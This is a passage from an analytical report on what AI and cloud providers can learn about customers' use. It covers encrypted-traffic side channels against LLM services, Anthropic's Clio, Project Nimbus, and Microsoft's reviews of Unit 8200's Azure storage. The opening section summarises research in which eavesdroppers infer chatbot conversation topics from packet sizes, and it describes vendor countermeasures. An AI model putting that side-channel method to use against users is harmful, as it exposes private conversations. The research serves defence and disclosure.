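In that experiment, nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results if only about one in 10,000 were. They calculated that for the same number of models, 17, an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms.

They advise caution about this projection, and their results justify it. If the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations, the share of flags that are correct stays at 100 per cent for eight of those models but drops to 10.5 per cent or less for the other nine. A single false alarm among about 2,300 background questions would produce the figure of 10.5 per cent, which appears for several models. So "100 per cent" probably means that no false alarm occurred in a test of roughly that size, which is too small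 to show how many would occur among 10,000 real conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning AI companies in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced fixes, while other companies had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of an answer. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. On another model, sending words in larger groups or mixing in fake packets reduced scores by similar amounts, but the fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think the random padding probably removes the practical risk from present techniques, although 92.9 per cent is still high. They collected the results for all 28 models before the fixes.

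Later work has moved from one topic to several. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to ten models 100 times each. From the traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy. They also sorted the prompts into six categories, including summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. For prompts that were not in the classifier's training data, and using only the traffic from the answers, accuracy was 67.4 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. Code and mathematics were the hardest to tell apart, probably because both produce long, step-by-step answers.

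The results were better for teams of AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out a task with some independence. Pouryousef and colleagues gave such teams ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and fixing software bugs, and identified the kind of task from the teams' traffic with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy. With the traffic of only one agent, accuracy was 66.5 or 78 per cent, depending on how the team was organised. But when they trained the classifier on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent.

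All of this took place in what researchers call a closed world, where every example belonged to a category the classifier had learned. A real customer may be doing something outside those categories. If a ministry used agents to sort intercepted messages, the classifier would still assign the work to one of its ten categories, perhaps contract analysis.

The company that runs an AI service has little use for such methods, because its own computers already process the prompts in readable form. The methods could be useful to a company that only hosts the machine. If the ministry runs its own model on a rented machine with encrypted memory, and its analysts question the model over the network, the host can't read the prompts but can measure the packets. McDonald and Bar Or worried about governments and internet companies spying on ordinary users, whereas here a company would be using the same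 technique on a government.

The host would learn roughly what the content was, and occasionally might learn more. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an earlier attack based on the lengths of word fragments reconstructed 27 per cent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. But the paper also notes that traffic analysis needs a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, gives only a probability, and doesn't identify the user. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reveals a little more about the user, by recognising which AI agents a person uses and drawing inferences about the person from that. The host would still struggle to tell the ministry's payroll office from its interception unit if both used the same connection.

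Even if a provider infers the topic correctly, it may not learn the customer's purpose, which the content itself may not reveal either. It is also unclear whether a provider that has promised not to look at content should make such inferences at all. It would keep to the wording of the promise, since it never decrypts anything, but it would still learn part of what the promise was meant to protect.

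### Summaries that no person checks against the originals

If a provider already handles readable conversations, it can have software read them and show its staff only the overall pattern. Anthropic described such a system in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024). An AI model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. A program groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Another check removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations.

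To test the groups' accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put them in the right categories 94 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for guessing. They then ran it on a million real conversations with Claude and found thousands of groups, on topics from building websites to interpreting dreams. Anthropic also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, a pattern that isn't visible in any single conversation.

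Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the method costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. If a phone transcript took about as much processing as a chat, summarising the ministry's twenty million phone calls would cost less than $10,000 a month. A provider with access to the transcripts could therefore hardly claim that there were too many to examine.

Yet the published study would have missed the ministry. It covered only the free and individual paid versions of Claude. Anthropic left out business customers, including everyone who connects their own software to the model, and customers with zero retention. Clio's privacy rules would probably have removed the ministry even if the study had included such customers. Clio discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, so it would delete a group of twenty million transcripts from a single account. Its definition of private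 information also includes details that could identify specific organisations. Anthropic could set these rules differently for an investigation, so they reflect a choice about whose privacy to protect and don't show that the technique can't work.

A government customer might have good reason to want that protection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from such summaries despite their minimum group sizes and automated privacy checks. A ministry that let a provider produce only aggregate statistics would still run some risk of exposing its secrets.

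*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of this kind, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and AI models then sorted the messages into fixed categories in five different ways, without any person reading them. Nearly 80 per cent of use fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The study excluded users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. It also excluded OpenAI's business, enterprise and education plans, so a ministry with an organisational account would not appear in it either.

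The categories would have hidden much of the ministry's work even if OpenAI had included it. Chatterji and colleagues count translation as a form of writing, so an analyst translating an intercepted message would fall into the same category as someone polishing a cover letter. A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), notes that OpenAI's categories are deliberately coarse so that they stay stable across hundreds of millions of conversations. "Seeking information", for example, can mean interpreting medical symptoms or looking up celebrity trivia. The later study grouped conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into between 36 and 53 topics for each country, so a provider could evidently use finer categories if it wanted to.

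These systems come closest to showing purpose, because software reads the content and people often tell an AI model why they want something. A phone call sent for transcription comes with no such explanation. Chatterji and colleagues classified messages by whether they were for paid work, which is a crude kind of purpose. An analyst who asked a model to translate a set of messages and list everyone who mentioned a protest would reveal much more about their purpose.

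### Why a good classifier can still produce mostly false alarms

The experiments above tested classifiers on datasets in which the target activity was common. Well over half of Rahman and Tajdari's recordings, for example, were of training. Prohibited use may be very rare among a large provider's customers, and if it is, a flag from the same classifier would be more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 99 per cent of prohibited workloads and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If a provider ran it on a million workloads, of which 100 were prohibited, it would catch 99 of those and wrongly flag 9,999 others. Staff would have about 10,100 flags to investigate, and fewer than 1 per cent of them would be correct. At an hour each, that would take one person more than five years, nearly all of it spent questioning customers who had done nothing wrong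 or looking at their data. At the false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would be about 30,600 false flags.

Now suppose the provider runs the same classifier on one customer, and already thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this customer is breaking the rules. Imagine 1,000 customers in that position, 200 of them guilty. The classifier would flag 198 of the guilty and 8 of the 800 innocent, so a flag raises the probability of guilt from 20 per cent to 198 out of 206, or about 96 per cent. This is higher than in the blanket search only because one in five of these customers was guilty to begin with, compared with one in 10,000 workloads there.

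Targeted review can therefore work where blanket monitoring fails, but it requires an initial suspicion from another source, such as a press report, an employee's complaint or the provider's own business records, which Microsoft searched in 2025. For the same reason, proposals to require such tools need to specify when a provider must use them, as well as how accurate they should be.

Disguise weakens a clean result more than it weakens a flag. If guilty customers in the example could disguise their work and halve the detection rate, to about 50 per cent, about 93 per cent of flagged customers would still be guilty. But the chance that an unflagged customer was guilty would rise from about 0.3 per cent to about 11 per cent. A provider that scanned a customer who expected to be scanned, and found nothing, would therefore learn much less than the classifier's advertised accuracy suggests.

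A permitted job that resembles a forbidden one will probably trigger a flag every time it runs, so ten flags on the same job may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

The 96 per cent figure also applies only if the classifier was built to recognise the use the contract forbids. None of these experiments tested a category such as "mass surveillance of civilians". A classifier might leave little doubt that the ministry was transcribing speech in bulk without showing whose speech it was.

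## What a contract lets the provider see: Project Nimbus

Logs and classifiers cover only work that has already started. Contracts, and the papers a company writes while deciding whether to sign them, come earlier and record what the provider expected to see and what it agreed to leave alone. Companies also tend to be franker in these documents than in press statements, because nobody has yet accused them of anything. Leaks and official publications have revealed an unusual number of such papers about Project Nimbus, the cloud contract that Israel's government signed with Google and Amazon in 2021.

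Google and Amazon share the $1.2 billion contract, which runs for an initial seven years. They built data centres in Israel to which ministries, security agencies and military units can move their data and software. Customers include the Ministry of Defense, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and Shin Bet, the domestic security service. *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (Biddle, 2024) reports that the country's main weapons companies must also buy cloud services from both companies. Nimbus resembles a government region run by the provider's own staff, so both companies should be able to see which services each account uses and how much.

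### What Google expected before it signed

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an email that Google lawyer Edward du Boulay sent to executives in December 2020, while the company was preparing its bid. He warned that if Google won, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract without Google's consent, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use.

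The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, published in May 2025, describes two internal reports from Google's cloud business. The first, from January 2021, set out the risks and rewards of the project, and Google drafted the second after winning the contract that spring. Google estimated that a data centre in Israel could earn it $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, nearly three times the value of the whole Nimbus contract, half of which might go to Amazon. The estimate was so high because it also counted private customers, such as banks and the drug maker Teva, so it is a poor guide to how much Google expected to earn from the army.

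Google's staff wrote in a report that the company's services could facilitate human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and damage its reputation. They said Google would struggle to prevent this because it would have "very limited visibility" into how the government used the software. It also could not restrict which services or information the government, including the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the laws that applied to them.

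Other terms would make it hard for anyone outside Israel to find out more. Israel would have exclusive legal jurisdiction over the project. If a foreign government sought access to the data, Google would have to notify Israel as early as possible and "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" the request. According to the second report, Google must also consult the Israeli authorities before responding to law enforcement, and in some cases get their approval. This could cause Google to breach legal orders in other countries. Israel could extend the contract up to 23 years, and Google would have little ability to leave.

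Google bills for use, so it must see some usage data, and "very limited visibility" probably refers to the content and purpose of that use. The Intercept attributes the limit to the way Israel wrote the contract, not to encryption or an air gap. If that is right, the limit comes more from Google's promise not to look than from a technical barrier, and Google could have avoided making that promise by not bidding.

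The clause on lawful use also narrows what Google has reason to find out. Suppose the defence ministry moves its phone recordings to Nimbus. Under its standard terms, Google could ask whether the ministry was violating the rights of the people recorded. Under the clause in the report, it could ask only whether the law that applies to the ministry allows the recording, which the ministry's own lawyers would be much better placed to answer. Even full access to the recordings would not help Google much if nearly everything in them was permitted.

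Google's staff recommended securing "additional assurances" that Israel would not use the services to violate human rights. The Intercept could not establish whether Google got any. According to the first report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to personally approve the deal with full understanding of the risks before Google submitted its proposal. If he did, the company can't easily argue that only junior staff knew about the warning.

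Google also hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to examine the deal. It advised Google to withhold machine learning and other AI tools from the Israeli military. The advice was practical for a provider that expects to see very little, because a provider can choose which products to sell without monitoring their use. But the contract seems to have ruled out this option too, since Google could not restrict the services that the Ministry of Defense chose. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the ministry. So Google apparently either rejected the advice or signed a contract that prevented it from complying.

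León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, reviewed parts of the first report. According to the institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, he thinks that Google's foreknowledge could expose it to legal liability. He also thinks that a company that accepts in advance that it cannot check its customer's use has abandoned the idea of due diligence. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard that Google says it follows, companies should keep assessing the harm they may be linked to. His claim about due diligence goes slightly too far, since Google could still examine its own business records, read the press and interview its engineers. But an assessment based on those sources would depend heavily on what the customer, or a leaker, chose to reveal.

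Shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, proposed an independent audit of how the company determines whether military and surveillance customers contribute to human rights harms in conflict zones, and named Nimbus as one of the risks. In 2025 Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal, citing the company's existing oversight, the UN principles and Google's AI Principles. Google had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles in February of that year.

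### The Classified Team

Both internal reports describe a Classified Team of Google employees who are Israeli nationals with security clearances. Israel would give the team information that its members could not share with Google. They would also take part in specialised training with government security agencies and in joint drills based on specific threats. According to the first report, Google Cloud had no such arrangement with any other country.

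The drills suggest that the team's main job was to protect the data centres. An engineer can learn that hackers plan to attack a particular server without learning what the server is for. But people who rehearse the defence of a military system probably find out which parts the army most needs, and perhaps why. The reports describe plans from 2021, so they don't show what team members have actually learned about the customers' work.

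Suppose a member of the team learns in a briefing that the ministry's recordings include the calls of everyone in a certain city. A Google employee now knows this through their work, but the managers who decide on contracts, the staff who review human rights risks and the spokespeople who answer journalists don't, and their colleague isn't allowed to tell them.

Google agreed in advance that certain information would stop at certain employees. In most large companies, information fails to reach the top because someone forgets to pass it on or is afraid to, so it would be misleading to call Google's situation ordinary ignorance. It seems more accurate to say that part of Google knows and isn't allowed to tell the rest than to say simply that Google does or doesn't know. Whether a court would treat the employees' knowledge as the company's is a separate question.

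The arrangement also limits what an internal investigation could establish. Google could search the emails of its account managers and support engineers, much as Microsoft searched its own business records in 2025. But it presumably could not make the Classified Team, the employees most likely to have evidence of abuse, reveal what Israel had told them in confidence. Investigators could therefore find no evidence of abuse even if those employees had some.

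The most sensitive work may take place under a contract other than Nimbus. According to the internal papers, Nimbus covers unclassified work from the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, and a second contract, code-named Natrolite, covers classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its part in Natrolite.

### Which rules apply

Google has answered criticism of Nimbus by saying that its ordinary rules apply and that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. In July 2024 a spokesperson told *Wired* that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". These rules prohibit customers from violating other people's legal rights and from uses that can cause death or serious injury. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, made both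 claims to employees at a question-and-answer session in October 2024.

Israel's contract documents give a different account. In December 2024, The Intercept quoted from a 63-page overview of Nimbus that the government had published on its procurement website. According to the overview, Israel has adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and these "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". The government may also make "any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. Another document covers a marketplace through which Israeli agencies obtain other companies' software on Google's cloud. It bars restrictions of any kind there, including rules on permitted use, and allows agencies to move in vital, highly sensitive systems. The Finance Ministry, which ran the tender, declined to release the adjusted terms because they are confidential.

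The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Google's second internal report suggests that Israel agreed to follow the acceptable use policy. But before Israel agreed, Google's staff had rated the risk of a violation as "relatively low", because a government was unlikely to post harmful content. They evidently saw the policy as a ban on things like computer viruses and sexual images. The report also notes that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the customer would prevail. Israel could therefore accept the policy without giving up much.

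"Not directed at" is also weaker than "not allowed for", because a contract designed mainly for tax offices and schools can still let an army use the service. When the Finance Ministry announced the deal in 2021, it said the contract would serve the "defense establishment", and Google's own reports show that the company expected work from Shin Bet, an intelligence service.

The Israeli documents are better evidence of what the terms allow than Google's statements are, because officials wrote them to tell suppliers and agencies what the contract permits, while Google was trying to reassure its staff and the public. The confidential terms might contain limits that the overview leaves out, but Google's spokesperson declined to discuss the adjusted terms and repeated that the company had been "very clear".

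Even if Google is right that its ordinary policy applies in full, the policy only shows what Israel has agreed to do. Google expected very limited visibility into Israel's use of its cloud, so it would have difficulty finding out whether Israel had kept to the agreement.

### No suspension, and a coded signal

In October 2025 the *Guardian*, with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they find that Israel has broken their terms of service. Doing so would "discriminate" against the government and expose the companies to financial penalties and a lawsuit. A ministry analysis of the deal lists only a few limits on use: Israel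 must obey its own law, respect copyright and not resell the companies' technology.

These reports fit what Israeli officials had said in public. According to The Intercept, when reporters asked soon after the award whether Google could ever cut Israel off, a Finance Ministry lawyer said the tender ruled this out. The Wire, an Indian news site that republished the *+972* article, also describes a government memo written some months after the signing. Its author noted approvingly that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to Israel's.

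A provider that can't suspend a customer has less reason to investigate it. If Google looked into the ministry's recordings and found a clear breach, it would have to either keep serving a customer it knew was breaking its rules or break the contract and face the penalty. It could avoid that choice by not looking. None of the papers shows that anyone at Google or Amazon reasoned this way. Microsoft, which worked for Israel under separate contracts, was able to withdraw some services in September 2025. According to The Wire, Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

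The leaked papers also describe a secret signal, known as the "winking mechanism". Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might order one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell Israel. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad, and such demands often come with a gag order. The contract therefore reportedly requires the company to send Israel a payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount identifies the country by its telephone code, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. A disclosure to the United States (code 1) would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one to Italy (code 39) to a payment of 3,900. If the company concluded that the gag order prevented even this, it would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, and Israel would learn that a disclosure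 had happened but not which country had received the data.

Former US prosecutors told the *Guardian* that such signals could violate an American company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Israeli officials had also noted that their demands "might collide" with US law. Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality duties. The Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless.

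None of these answers is a clear denial that the clause exists. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither company said whether it had ever sent such a payment. Amazon's answer might mean that it never put the clause into practice, or that it does not regard the payments as a way around confidentiality. The leaked papers are good evidence that Israel demanded the signal and that the companies agreed to it, but not that either company has used it.

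The clause is also indirect evidence of what the companies can see. A company can hand over only what it has, so Israeli officials must have thought that Google and Amazon could produce something a foreign investigator would want. They may have been thinking of metadata or encrypted files, or preparing for an unlikely case. But a foreign order would have been much less of a threat if Israel alone had held the keys to everything in the data centres, so officials who went to this much trouble probably did not believe that all the content was out of the companies' reach.

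### From permission to use

A contract that allows Israel to use any service for any lawful purpose does not show how Israel has used the services. The OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024), an entry in its monitor of AI harms, makes this distinction by classing a press article about protests and internal warnings at Google as evidence of a "hazard" (a credible risk) rather than an "incident", because the article documented no direct harm. The internal reports that Google wrote in 2021 could hardly have documented such harm either, because Israel had not yet moved its systems to the new data centres.

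Evidence of actual use comes mostly from Israelis. According to The Wire, a commander in the army's computing unit said the companies' cloud and AI services had given Israel "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Israeli security sources told *+972* that the army had made extensive use of the Nimbus data centres. If they are right, military work on Nimbus is not marginal, whatever the contract was meant for. But the commander's general statement about effectiveness doesn't identify a service, a date or an operation, so we can't tell from it whether a particular use broke anyone's rules.

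Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argue that the companies should not wait for that kind of detail. EFF has written to both companies since 2024. In 2026 it acknowledged that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for all the companies, but called waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness". It wants Google and Amazon to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus and to commit to suspending services when there is a credible risk of serious harm. The reported ban on suspension means they may be unable to make that commitment without breaking the contract.

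"Wilful blindness" is probably too strong a charge to base on the 2021 documents alone, because in them Google's staff wrote that its services *could* facilitate violations, not that they probably would. The accusation has become more serious as reports of military use have accumulated, since each report gives the companies another reason to ask how their services are being used. EFF says that Google has repeatedly promised to answer its questions but taken no meaningful action, and that Amazon has ignored its letters.

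### Amazon's answer

Amazon signed the same contract and has said much less about it. The internal risk reports are Google's, so they can't show what Amazon's lawyers foresaw. Amazon usually replies that it respects its customers' privacy and does not "discuss our relationship without their consent, or have visibility into their workloads". Only the statement about visibility is a claim about what Amazon can see. Declining to discuss a customer is a choice, which a company could make even if it knew a great deal about that customer.

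Amazon gave this reply in October 2025, when the *Guardian* asked about the army's large collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Intelligence sources had told the newspaper that the army planned to move the collection from Microsoft's cloud to AWS. Davies and Abraham noted that Amazon did not answer when asked whether it knew about the plan. Amazon would have needed little visibility into workloads to answer, because a customer that wants to move a very large archive often discusses capacity and price with its new provider beforehand. Amazon could have searched its sales records for such a conversation without opening any recordings.

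A more specific report appeared on 16 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the *Guardian* used leaked documents and military sources to report that an army department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The department wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* dates the upload to early 2024 and says soldiers had routinely photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza. The army compared photographs with its databases to identify people and flag suspected militants.

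According to Akram-Boshar's (2026) summary of the documents in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, the army told Amazon that it had uploaded the images specifically for facial recognition. If so, Amazon would have had this information in its own correspondence, without needing to infer the use from metadata or look at any photographs. It would also have had a record of the department's use of Rekognition, which can work only by processing readable images.

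AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud. This could be true if "visibility" means watching the work as it happens, but it leaves open whether Amazon received the army's message. AWS also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying that customers "regularly visit our offices for briefings and meetings" and that these visits were routine. That may well be true, but routine meetings are a common way for a supplier to learn what a customer is trying to do.

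The evidence for the message is weaker than the evidence for Google's 2021 reports, from which The Intercept quoted many passages. ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026), an Israeli news report, points out that the *Guardian* article did not show the documents, so outsiders can't check what the army wrote or who at Amazon read it. The wording matters because facial recognition can serve several purposes. According to the Jerusalem Post, the army reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to look for both hostages and people suspected of terrorism. If the message mentioned only facial recognition, Amazon could not have learned from it which of these searches it was helping with, or that the army had photographed people as they fled.

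The documents also don't show what happened to anyone in the photographs. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the documents don't establish how certain a match had to be, whether a person checked it, or whether Rekognition determined any particular arrest. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that facial recognition in Gaza wrongly identified civilians as militants, but the accounts of the Amazon documents don't connect those mistakes to Rekognition. Amazon could clear up part of this without looking at the army's photographs, by saying whether it received the message and what it did next.

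## A company investigates its customer: Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft twice searched its own correspondence and accounts for evidence of how part of the Israeli army was using its cloud, something Amazon has not publicly done. In May it reported finding nothing wrong, but in September it switched off some of the army's services. Much of the evidence must already have been in its files in May, so the case is a good test of what a provider can find out about a customer and how easily it can miss it.

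### The 2021 meeting and what followed

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit. Like the US National Security Agency, it intercepts phone calls and messages. In November 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, visited Microsoft's headquarters and met the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Most of what outsiders know about the meeting comes from +972 Magazine's August 2025 article *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which reports a joint investigation with the *Guardian* and Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the *Guardian* obtained internal Microsoft documents.

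The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but Sariel wanted to keep everyone's, which required more space. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". The suspects alone could not have made nearly that many. About 5.3 million Palestinians live in the West Bank and Gaza, by the figures in Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*, so the goal amounts to four or five calls a day per person.

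According to +972 Magazine, Nadella supported building a customised and segregated area within Azure for the unit. By early 2022 engineers from both organisations were designing it together so that the unit could use Microsoft's cloud from inside its own bases. A Microsoft document described their contact as "daily, top down and bottom up". Some of the engineers were veterans of Unit 8200, which one intelligence source said made the work "much easier". The unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and noted that the unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data.

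Microsoft therefore knew much more about this customer than a cloud provider usually does. It knew which unit it was dealing with, who commanded it and roughly how much data the unit planned to store. What Microsoft knew about the project's purpose is less clear. The leaked documents don't seem to state its ultimate goal, and the summaries of the 2021 meeting don't mention Palestinians.

Microsoft gave the reporters a different account. It said Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company's work with the unit was about protecting Israel from cyberattacks. The unit's leaders had tested Azure to assess how well it would protect their data. The accounts are partly compatible, because anyone planning to store secret files on someone else's computers would test the security first. But a security test doesn't explain a plan to move most of an intelligence unit's data,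 or a forecast of hundreds of millions of dollars.

One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had received clearer hints. They weren't supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing, the source said, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when the customer says that its servers are full and the files are audio.

Audio files from an interception unit are very probably intercepted speech. But they could come from wiretaps on particular suspects, which would not necessarily break Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance. The remark about full servers is better evidence of mass surveillance, because the unit's servers had been large enough for tens of thousands of suspects. An executive who heard both remarks and knew how much space the unit wanted would have had good reason to suspect that it was recording far more people than that. However,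 the claim that executives must have realised this comes from one anonymous source, and the article quotes no email in which an executive wrote it down.

Microsoft denied this through a spokesperson, who said the company had at no time been aware that its services were used to surveil civilians or collect their phone conversations. If a manager in Israel had worked out what the files were and told nobody, the denial could be sincere even though one of the company's employees knew. Google's Nimbus papers describe a team whose members could not share certain information with the company. Nobody has published a Microsoft contract clause with a comparable restriction, so if information stopped at the subsidiary, it is harder to say why.

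### The May 2025 review

Earlier in 2025, the same reporters had revealed that dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and that Microsoft's sales to the army had risen steeply during the war in Gaza. Employees protested, and Microsoft reviewed its dealings with the army internally and hired an outside law firm to establish more facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. It said they had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

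Microsoft's caveat that it lacked visibility applied only to customers' own servers and devices, and to the government cloud that other companies supplied to the ministry. The caveat was accurate, but it can't explain why the review missed the recordings that the reporters described in August. Those were reportedly in Azure, on Microsoft's own machines in the Netherlands, where the company meters what customers store.

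The reviewers may have been looking for evidence that Microsoft's technology was helping the army to attack people, since employees and the press had mostly asked about that. A stored phone call harms nobody until someone acts on it. Microsoft also noted that armies typically use specialised software for surveillance, and that it had not supplied any to the ministry. That could be true even if the army stored its recordings on Microsoft's servers. But Microsoft also reported finding no evidence that the ministry had failed to comply with its terms, and in August it said that those terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance. To check compliance with that rule, the reviewers would have needed to ask what an interception unit was keeping in its large Azure account.

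Employees may also have left things out. Arab News, summarising a *Guardian* report from August 2025, wrote that the May finding relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. Senior executives in the United States had begun to doubt what those staff had told them, and wondered whether some felt more loyal to their country than to the company. The *Guardian* identified several employees who had helped manage projects with Unit 8200. All had posted online that they had served in the unit or were reservists in it.

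The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". The published evidence does not justify that much confidence. The claim of concealment comes from unnamed sources, and it suits Microsoft's headquarters because it shifts blame to a subsidiary. Veterans of Unit 8200 are also common in Israel's technology industry, so having served there is weak evidence that someone lied, although a serving reservist does have a conflict of interest. When the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent internal Microsoft files to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025, Microsoft disputed the group's criticism of how effective the company's inquiries had been, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025).

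Even if employees hid what they knew, the reviewers didn't have to rely on them, because a storage bill doesn't depend on the account manager's honesty. A sudden increase in the bill would have given the reviewers something specific to ask about.

### What 11,500 terabytes could hold

The leaked documents cited in the August investigation suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine says the Dutch total is equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio.

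Converting 11,500 terabytes to 200 million hours implies that each second of audio takes up about 128 kilobits (92 quadrillion bits divided by 720 billion seconds). That rate is plausible for audio and common for music files. Ordinary telephone quality needs only 64 kilobits a second, so the same space would hold about 400 million hours. Mobile networks compress speech much more, often to around 12 kilobits a second, which would make room for more than two billion hours. The number of hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even if the number of terabytes is right.

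The reporters probably calculated the 200 million hours by assuming a standard recording rate, so the figure is not evidence that the files were audio. The same space would hold about 12.8 million hours of video at 2 megabits a second, which 1,460 cameras running day and night would produce in a year. An army could also fill it with drone footage, satellite images and backups of its office computers. +972 Magazine acknowledges that the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes this too.

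The volume also seems too small for the goal of a million calls an hour. If calls lasted three minutes on average, that rate would produce 200 million hours of audio in less than six months, but the engineers had begun their work in early 2022. The unit may never have come near its goal, may have deleted most of what it recorded, or may have compressed the calls much more than assumed in the conversion.

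Volume alone doesn't show what the data is or which unit it belongs to, but it is much more useful to someone who knows both. Suppose all of the data were phone calls at the rate the reporters used, and all of it belonged to Unit 8200. If the unit had recorded only 50,000 suspects, each on the phone for an hour a day, it would have needed about 11 years to collect 200 million hours, but it had at most three and a half. Someone who knew the volume, the type of file and the unit could therefore have almost ruled out targeted wiretapping without listening to any calls.

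The reporters learned the volume of data from Microsoft's documents and the type of file from intelligence officers, but could not say how much of it belonged to the unit. Microsoft was better placed to find out. In September it disabled particular subscriptions belonging to one unit within the ministry, so it must have been able to distinguish that unit's accounts from the others.

### The September shutdown

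On 15 August 2025, nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a formal review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with an outside technical consultancy. On 25 September Smith told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's services.

The investigators worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft says that its own staff, the lawyers and the consultants did not open the ministry's files. In the business records, they found evidence that supported "elements" of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and information about its use of AI services.

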